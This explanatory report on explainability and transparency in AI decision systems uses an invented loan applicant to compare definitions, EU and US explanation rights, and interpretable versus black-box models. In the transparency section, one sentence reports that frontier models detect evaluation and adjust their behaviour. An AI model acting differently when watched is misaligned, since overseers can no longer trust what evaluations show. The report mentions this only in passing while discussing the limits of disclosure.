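# Explainability and transparency in AI decision systems: what it takes for a tool to be explainable to a layperson

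## What transparency, interpretability and explainability mean

Lawmakers, researchers and the public want transparency and explainability from software that helps decide things about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare benefit or a course of treatment. Interest in the subject goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s (Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). It revived when organisations began to use far more complex programs, some trained on terabytes of data. A third term, interpretability, usually appears alongside the other two, and writers use all three so loosely that two people can agree a tool must be "interpretable" but mean incompatible things.

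A decision system is everything that produces a decision: the software, the data that goes into it, the cut-off that separates yes from no, and the people who act on the result. Its central part is a model, a procedure that turns facts about a case, called inputs or features, into an output such as a score, a category or a recommendation. Experts sometimes write a model by hand. In machine learning, a program sets the model's numbers so that its outputs fit past cases as closely as possible. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) define decision systems broadly enough to include models that score people, language models that write assessments, and software agents that make a series of decisions for someone.

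*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives the usual definition of a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people can see and understand, but whose path from one to the other they can't explain. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also counts any proprietary function as a black box, however simple it is. A court order can make an owner disclose a proprietary function, but disclosure doesn't help when a function is too complicated for anyone to understand.

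The decision subject is the person whom the system's decision concerns. The operator uses the system's output at work, as a loan officer, a caseworker or a doctor does. A layperson has no training in statistics, computing or the field of the decision. One person can fill more than one of these roles. A cardiologist is an operator on the ward, but when she applies for a mortgage she is a decision subject and very probably a layperson.

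### Ana's loan application

An invented lender scores its applicants with a formula short enough to print:

Score = 40 + 0.6 × income − 0.5 × card use − 8 × late payments + 2 × years at address

Income is in thousands of euros a year, card use is the percentage of the credit card limit that the applicant has used, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. Ana earns 30,000 euros, uses 60 per cent of her limit, has one late payment on record and has lived at the same address for three years. Her score starts at 40. Her income adds 18 points, her card use subtracts 30, her late payment subtracts 8 and her three years at the same address add 6. Her total is 26, so the lender refuses her.

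A tool like this is a scorecard, or in statistical terms a linear model, because each input counts in proportion to its size. Rudin traces hand-made scoring systems to a 1928 criminological model that predicted who would break parole. Anyone could read that model, but this did not make it fair, since it gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

### Four sets of definitions

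Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and offered a taxonomy. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote a polemic in favor of models that people can read. Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on experimental psychology to distinguish explainability from interpretability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk management framework, adopted much of his distinction and covered transparency as well.

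| | Transparency | Interpretability | Explanation or explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Understanding of how the model works | Umbrella term for transparency and after-the-fact explanation | Information drawn from a finished model, which may leave its working obscure |
| Rudin | At the full end of a spectrum, a grasp of how all the variables jointly relate | A model constrained in form so as to be useful to someone or to respect what is known of the field | A second model that imitates a black box |
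| Broniatowski | Outside his distinction | What an output means to its user, given the tool's purpose | An accurate description of the mechanism behind an output |
| NIST | Availability of information about the system ("what happened") | The meaning of the output in context ("why") | The mechanism of the system ("how") |

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean that people can understand a model, not that its details are disclosed. He looks for it in the whole model, its parts and its training. A model has *simulatability* when a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Ana's scorecard passes easily because it needs only four multiplications and some addition. *Decomposability* requires each input, number and calculation to make intuitive sense on its own, like the rule that each late payment subtracts eight points. *Algorithmic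 transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations.

Even a simple linear model can lose the first two of these properties. If Ana's scorecard had four hundred inputs, it would still be linear, but no one would work through it at a desk. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, and thought that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a deep enough tree. Decomposability has a subtler weakness, because the weight on one input depends on which others the modeller included. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of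 flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, "two points per year at the address" may look like a fact about addresses when it partly reflects what the lender left out.

Lipton also counted post-hoc explanations as a form of interpretability. People extract these from a model after training, as a sentence of text, a picture, a list of similar cases, or a simple model that approximates the original for cases close to a given one. He observed that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, since the way we make decisions may differ from the way we explain them. He also warned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

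Rudin thinks the umbrella term covers two things that should be kept separate. An interpretable model provides its own account of how it works. An explanation, as her field uses the word, is a separate model that reproduces most of what a black box does. It must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary. Under Broniatowski's definition, an explanation must describe the mechanism accurately. Rudin would presumably call the printed scorecard, with Ana's figures worked through, an interpretable model, while Broniatowski would call it an explanation, better suited to a technician than to Ana. For him, the interpretation would be what a score of 26 means for someone who wants a loan.

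Broniatowski illustrates the difference between explanation and interpretation with a car's check-engine light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account in which people store both an exact version of what they see and a rough gist of its meaning, and prefer to decide using the roughest version that still distinguishes the options. The distinction is useful but hard to apply consistently. When Broniatowski discusses a rejected tenant, the missing rental history is first part of the interpretation, because the applicant can build one up. A paragraph later, it is the content of a causal explanation, "because you don't have a rental history".

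NIST's version also oddly assigns "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. Ana will ask "why did you refuse me?", and in ordinary English the answer is an explanation. NIST has also changed how it defines transparency. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied the term to whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance, but by 2023 it meant the availability of information. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is now under revision, although the changes the White House requested in July 2025 concern its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

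People who write about the subject professionally also confuse these terms. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, discuss tools such as early-warning systems that flag students at risk of failing. Their chapter credited Lipton with a taxonomy that has explainability at the top and transparency and interpretability beneath it. In the version they posted in November 2026, a footnote added after publication corrects this to interpretability at the top, with transparency and post-hoc explanations as its branches. In another footnote, they acknowledge that the chapter applies to explainability a definition that the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wrote for interpretability. They attribute both errors to oversight and clarify that they use "interpretability" mainly for post-hoc explanations, which Rudin excludes from the term. A school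 authority that had read the chapter and a supplier that had read Rudin could therefore sign a contract for an "interpretable" grading tool, with the authority expecting post-hoc explanations and the supplier not intending to provide them.

### The usage from here on

Writers define these terms differently, so this report gives each one a single meaning. *Transparency* means that information about the tool, its data and its use is available to those entitled to it, whether or not they can understand it. That is close to NIST's sense and far from Lipton's. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* uses a more demanding sense, in which disclosure leads to transparency only when the audience also receives and understands the information. The narrower meaning is useful in practice because an auditor can check whether a lender has published its formula without asking applicants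 whether they understood it. It also distinguishes a lender that has hidden its formula from one that has published it in a form nobody can use, and the two need different remedies.

An *interpretable model* is one whose own steps from input to output a person can follow. This is what Lipton calls simulatability, and it is roughly how Rudin uses the term. *Interpreting an output* is a skill needed mostly by operators. It involves knowing what the output means, what it is based on and when not to rely on it. Broniatowski imagines a doctor whose software puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5 to 10 per cent and advises against antibiotics. She doesn't need to know the model's coefficients, but she does need to understand that the drug would almost certainly not help and could do harm, and to notice when a patient is prone enough to infection to warrant an exception.

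An *explanation* is an account given to a particular person of why the tool produced a particular output or how it generally behaves. It is *faithful* if it correctly reports what drove the output. An explanation can be a *feature attribution*, which states how much each input contributed to the output, or a *counterfactual explanation*, which states changes to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

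A tool is *explainable to a layperson* when a layperson can use the explanation to do something stated in advance, such as predict, question or change the outcome. Lipton similarly wrote that papers on post-hoc methods should state an objective and show evidence that the method achieves it. One common test is *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what the tool will output for a new case. Operators risk *overreliance*, which means following the tool's output when it is wrong.

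### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Much of the later work on opacity builds on Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which traced opacity to three sources. As *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them, the first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately conceals how a system works. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is scale, since machine learning optimises over a great many dimensions at once, which human reasoning does not do.

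Disclosure removes secrecy but doesn't solve the problems of technical illiteracy and scale. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends addressing illiteracy through education in computational thinking and independent experts who advise the people affected. To address scale, it recommends models that people can read, which may be less accurate. Rudin says that there is often no such loss of accuracy.

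Illiteracy and scale are less distinct than the list suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in treating opacity as dependent on the user as well as the system, and points out that someone able to understand a model in principle may fail in practice because it has too many weights and connections to go through. More schooling will not help that person. Scale also takes more than one form. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the data led to the model's weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why a given input yields a given output. Ana's complaint would be about inference opacity, while a regulator with doubts about the lender's records might care more about training opacity.

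People also disagree about how much secrecy deserves protection. New York City assigns children to schools using priority rules and random lottery numbers, and according to Cofone and Strandburg, officials do not disclose the process to parents. The officials cite trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. Cofone and Strandburg respond that disclosure seriously increases the threat of gaming only when four conditions hold: the input is an imperfect proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know, people can change it, changing it is worthwhile for them, and the change leaves their true eligibility the same.

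Of Ana's four inputs, card use fits these conditions best. Lipton describes how borrowers can game it by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. If Ana's bank doubled her limit, her card use would fall from 60 to 30 per cent and her score would rise by 15 points to 41, though she would still owe the same amount. The other inputs fit less well because her late payment has already happened, her years at an address increase by only one a year, and a higher income really would make her a better risk. Fear of gaming is therefore a reason to hide at most one of the four weights, and perhaps a better reason to find a sounder measure of debt.

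Disclosure still has some use when nobody can follow the model. Cofone and Strandburg think the literature overstates technical opacity, because an organisation can reveal what its system aims at, what data went into it and how its errors are distributed across groups, whatever the type of model. The public can use these facts to judge the quality of the lender's decisions, though Ana could not work out from them why she was refused. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes a harder case, in which recent frontier models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve that problem.

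### Where the properties come apart

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will offend again, is the standard example of a fairly simple model that is kept secret. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner disclosed it. Rost agrees that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, given access. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not verify the method but let judges keep consulting the tool, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat the score as decisive. An order to disclose the formula would help statisticians a great deal, but COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and a defendant who obtained the formula would still need help understanding it.

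Published code can still be unintelligible to a layperson. The source code of CORELS, a program that searches data for short lists of if-then rules, is public, as is the Florida data behind Rudin's example. The program relies on theorems that shrink the search and on a custom library for fast operations on bits, so a defendant without training will learn nothing from reading it. But a layperson can apply the rules it produces in seconds. One list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. A lender that says it has "published its algorithm" may therefore have released the program that builds the model but not the model itself. Or it may have released every weight of a neural network with millions of them, in which case the tool is transparent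 but nobody can follow how it reaches a decision.

People who have never seen a model can still receive usable advice about it. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, a close relative of Ana's scorecard, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. According to Lipton, FICO and the credit bureau Experian also suggest guides to improving one's rating. A borrower can follow such a guide but has no means of checking whether its advice is faithful to the model.

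If Ana's lender published its formula on its website, the tool would be transparent. The model is already interpretable, at least to anyone comfortable with a weighted sum, though Ana may not be. Even if she can calculate the 26 herself, she cannot learn from the formula what figure for card use the lender had on file, whether the late payment was really hers, or whom she can ask for a review.

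## Deciding what the affected person must be told

Publishing the formula would not be enough for Ana, so her lender should decide what a refused applicant should be able to do after reading the refusal letter. Lawmakers have asked for four things, in various combinations. An applicant may need to know that a tool played a part in the decision. She may need to understand which facts about her counted and whether each one helped or hurt her application. She may want to contest the decision because a fact is wrong or because the lender ignored something that matters. Or she may accept it and want to get a different decision next time.

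Each of these requires different information. To contest the late payment, Ana needs its date, the name of the company that reported it and somewhere to send a complaint. She doesn't need to know that it lowered her score by eight points. To change the next decision, she does need the points or a substitute for them, because removing the late payment would raise her score only from 26 to 34, while cutting her card use from 60 to 12 per cent of her limit would raise it to exactly 50.

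The legal duties divide into two kinds. Under a duty to disclose, an organisation must release certain facts, such as that it uses a tool and what kinds of data go into it. It has complied once those facts are available. Under a duty to explain, it must explain a particular decision to a particular person in terms they can follow. The practical reason for a duty to explain, according to the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), is that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

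### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are made by software alone and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

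Lawyers argued for years over whether those words create a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a non-binding recital. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article on the EU's AI Act, does not address that dispute and describes the GDPR's provisions as mainly rights to information, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since gone much further.

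The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the administrative court in Vienna was unsure what the agency had to disclose, so it referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU answered three years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

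According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled that the company owes the person an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied". From that account, she has to be able to tell what information about her went into the assessment and what part it played. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. Ana's lender therefore wouldn't comply by sending her only the formula. Showing her how the formula applied to her own figures would come closer, but she would still need to be able to follow it.

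The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful as well as understandable. A company that sends a plausible reason which played no part in the score has not described the procedure it applied, however clearly it writes.

The judges also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use the term. For Ana, it might read, "We would have approved you if you had been using 12 per cent of your card limit instead of 60." This would help her plan her next application and show her the figure for card use that the lender had on file. However, it would not tell her that the lender also had a late payment on file, so she could not object if that payment was never hers.

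Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. Newman (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling 'procedures'*, reported that EU judges had never before had to settle a conflict between the right of access and a company's interest in protecting its methods. The judges gave neither side automatic priority. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake, but Austria's did. The CJEU left the outcome of CK's case to the Vienna court, but its reading of the GDPR binds other national courts facing the same issue.

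An earlier ruling settles who owes the explanation when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had scored a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers make the decisions. In December 2023 the same court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency denies having decided anything.

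Both rulings concern decisions that software effectively makes alone. If a loan officer at Ana's bank weighs her score against her payslips and a conversation, and sometimes overrules it, Article 22 no longer applies, and Ana loses her firm claim to information about the logic. This gap is large because many decisions about loans, jobs and benefits involve a person somewhere in the process.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

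The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which Europe's privacy regulators cooperate, reported the fine in October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

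The investigation started with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights league passed to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found two breaches: Uber had taken fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped both practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

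A better explanation of the lockouts would not have prevented either breach. The information breach falls under Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, well before any decision about them. Under the ban on fully automated decisions, the lockouts would have been unlawful even if Uber had sent every driver an accurate and readable account of why the software had locked him out. Likewise, a lender that lets software refuse applicants without human review needs a legal basis for doing so, however well it explains the refusals.

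### Article 86 of the AI Act and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, covers some decisions in which a human takes part. *Article 86* (European Commission) gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, not the firm that built it, must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

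These high-risk systems are the ones listed in the Act's Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The annex covers uses in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reminds its members that the annex also covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

How much this right adds is debatable. The Commission left a right to explanation out of its first draft of the Act. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, calls the new right's added value questionable if the GDPR already contains such a right, but concludes that it can still be useful. It is probably most useful where a human signs off on the decision. Its weakness is the phrase "main elements", which an employer could try to satisfy by telling a rejected candidate that the software ranked applicants on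 experience and qualifications and that a manager read the top twenty. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 should go further and enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording supports that reading but does not require it, and the article itself creates no right to a review.

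In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on classifying and controlling Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. The amending regulation, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces the law from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its publication on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules would have taken effect.

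Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The full list of dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* makes no exception for Article 86, which, read literally, has applied since 2 August 2026. The same unofficial site gives that date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU has postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. A working paper from the Council of the EU on the proposed delay concluded that no system counts as high-risk until that article applies. On this reading, Article 86 is formally in force but covers nobody until December 2027. This interpretation is more convincing, although a claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists.

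Some people will have to wait beyond December 2027. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a scoring tool in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* criticises the delay because companies will keep using AI in hiring, credit scoring and insurance without having to prove that their systems are safe.

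The Act may not cover Ana's scorecard anyway. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the lender's staff chose the four weights themselves, the lender could argue that the scorecard is not an AI system. This would be an odd result for Ana, since the refusal would be worded the same either way and she would have the same reasons for wanting to understand it.

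### Rules written for credit

Borrowers in the EU now have a more useful right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which was adopted in 2023 and has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and takes effect through each country's own legislation. When a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

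The processing need only be *involved*, so the applicant keeps the right even if a loan officer signs the decision. The method of calculation is irrelevant, so the right covers a hand-written scorecard as well as a neural network. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An ordinary loan like Ana's will therefore fall mainly under the directive, and Article 86 will matter more to job applicants and people who claim benefits.

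The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or refer to internal policy. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, and the official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

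Under the same commentary, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Ana could work that out, but "proportion of card limit in use" would leave many people guessing whether the lender wanted them to borrow more or less. Regulation B also does not give her a right to have a person review the decision. If the refusal is based on a credit bureau's report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her see the report and dispute errors in it.

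The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explained how this duty applies to complex models in two circulars. The first, in 2022, said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The second, in 2023, warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form when the true reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B remain in place, so a lender that cannot give specific and accurate reasons is still in breach, and applicants can still sue. But lenders no longer have an official interpretation of the rule, and they presumably fear the regulator less.

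### Colorado and Australia

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have extended the duty to give reasons beyond credit to consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Organisations would have had to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far the system had contributed to it, and to offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. The state postponed the Act before it took effect, and the legislature later passed SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The text of SB 26-189 is therefore a better basis for preparing Colorado notices than summaries of the 2024 Act.

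From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making those decisions. The policy must describe the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved. If Ana lived in Australia, she could learn from the policy that her lender uses a computer to score applicants on information that includes their repayment records. The policy would be the same whether the lender had accepted or refused her.

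| Rule | Know that a tool played a part | Understand the decision | Contest it | Change the next one | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for fully automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with human review | Suggested by the CJEU, not required | Both |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Main elements only | No review of its own | No | Explain |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, with human review | No | Explain |
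| US Regulation B | No | Principal reasons, without direction | No review | Only if the reasons happen to help | Explain, thinly |
| Australian Privacy Act | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | Disclose |

Ana probably most wants to know what would get her approved next time, but none of these laws clearly requires a lender to tell her, so a lender that aims only to comply can leave it out.

### Checking Ana's refusal letter

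Statutes use words such as "clear" and "meaningful" without saying how to recognise the quality in a draft. NIST offers some help in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312, which Broniatowski co-wrote. The principles are voluntary and apply to systems of any kind. They also work as questions to put to a letter. Suppose that Ana's lender sent her this one:

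"We assessed your application using an automated scoring system. Unfortunately, you did not reach the score we require. We considered your income, your existing debts and your payment history."

| NIST principle | Question | Ana's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Does the system supply evidence or reasons for its output? | Barely. It lists topics and gives no reason except the score |
| Meaningful | Can the people it is meant for understand it? | She understands the words but cannot tell what counted against her |
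| Explanation accuracy | Does it correctly reflect how the system reached the output? | No. The formula ignores the size of her debts, and the letter omits her years at the address |
| Knowledge limits | Does the system work only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough? | The letter contains nothing on this |

The inaccuracy could cost Ana money. After reading "existing debts", she might spend her savings paying off a car loan, which would not change her score.

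*Meaningful* is the principle that most depends on the reader. NIST defines it by the intended audience and notes that what people find meaningful varies with their knowledge and experience, and changes over time. A loan officer who reads "payment history" knows to check the file for a missed instalment. Ana, who may not remember missing one, could think the phrase means that her record is too short. A drafter cannot establish that a letter is meaningful from the text alone, and must first identify the intended readers and then find out how such readers understand the letter.

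NIST also acknowledges that accuracy and meaning can conflict, since a complete account of the processing may be useless to a layperson and a short one leaves things out. Ana's lender hardly has this problem, because it could fit all four inputs, her figures and the points for each on half a page.

The knowledge-limits principle applies more to the tool than to the letter. NIST's example is a program for identifying birds, which should decline to answer when someone shows it an apple or a picture too blurred to judge. Ana's scorecard cannot decline. If the lender records an applicant without a credit card as using 0 per cent of her limit, someone identical to Ana but with no card scores 56 and gets the loan, though the lender knows less about how she handles credit. The lender could more easily write a truthful letter to either woman if it had first decided what the tool should do when that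 information is missing.

Unlike the European rules, the four principles also leave out what a person needs to contest a decision. A letter could meet all four and still not give Ana a telephone number. To cover contesting a decision as well as understanding it, the lender's checklist needs one line for how to reach a human reviewer and another for the data on file.

The lender can then write the requirement as things a reader either can or cannot do. After ten minutes with the letter, an applicant with no training should be able to say that software scored her, name card use as the largest deduction, and give the figure the lender used. She should also be able to say where to send proof that the late payment was not hers, and describe one change that would have brought her score to 50. The lender can meet most of these requirements by redrafting the letter. The last one also requires a tool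 that lets the lender work out what would have changed the result, and the lender should check that a tool can do this before buying it.

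## Choosing between a readable model and one explained afterwards

Suppose a supplier offers to replace the four-input scorecard at Ana's lender with a model that combines 200 inputs in ways nobody can follow. A second program would generate reasons for each refusal, and the supplier promises fewer bad loans. Before signing, the lender should find out how many fewer bad loans to expect, and whether applicants would understand the scorecard any better than the generated reasons.

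### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin would advise the lender to decline. She argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations attached.

One of Rudin's objections is that the second program may not be faithful to the black box. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and someone reading a letter can't tell whether their case is one of those. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because a program can reproduce another's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the tool US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that includes race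 can imitate one that doesn't.

Her other objections are practical. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who cannot see how it works may not know to allow for that. Long questionnaires also lead to more typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, a tool with 130 inputs will have at least one wrong answer in about 73 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent for Ana's scorecard. That problem comes from the number of inputs, so a linear model with 130 of them would have it too.

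### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better than readable models on structured data, which fit in a table whose columns mean something to a person, such as income or late payments. Better prediction is the usual defence of black boxes, and she accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage on images and sound.

Her evidence comes mostly from her own projects. The short list of age-and-priors rules described earlier has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, rival algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. In 2018 FICO asked entrants in a competition to build a black box for predicting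 credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead, which won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

She also gives a reason to expect the same result elsewhere. A limited set of past cases usually allows many different models that fit almost equally well, which she calls a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. This is a conjecture about typical data, not a proof, and a good simple model may exist but be hard to find. The program behind her rule list searches for the list with the lowest value of

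Share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) sets how much an extra rule must improve accuracy before the program adds it. If λ is 0.01, the rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the past cases, so whoever sets λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. The search took less than a minute on the Florida data. Rudin admits that such problems can be very hard for a computer to solve and that many organisations lack analysts who can build interpretable models, but she thinks the extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

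Other researchers are more cautious. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) accepts that simplifying a model sometimes makes it less accurate, and advises checking accuracy first, since any analysis of a model that represents the problem badly is suspect. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) says only that some applications can be both interpretable and accurate. Agarwal, in *Trade offs between fairness and interpretability*, shows within a formal framework that for any simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The lender could probably improve Ana's scorecard by adding a fifth line for people without a credit card, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement large enough to justify a longer formula.

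*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese pupils would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The study assumed that staff could deal with only a quarter of the pupils or houses, so besides overall accuracy it measured precision, the share of correct picks among the quarter that each model ranked highest.

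| | Pupils: accuracy | Pupils: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best black box | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Best interpretable model | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Baseline that ignores the inputs | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The interpretable models were one point less accurate overall than the black box. But on the houses, the black box would send assessors to the right address 85 times in 100, compared with 78 for the best interpretable model. A tax office that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference.

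Later work has improved both kinds of model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty tables of data and found no strict trade-off. An additive model works like Ana's scorecard, except that each input contributes through a curve instead of at a fixed rate, so a tenth year at the same address could add less than the second. A paper published the same year on TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables, reported that it beat well-tuned conventional models on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A lender should therefore expect a small gap on data like Ana's, but has to measure it on its own applicants.

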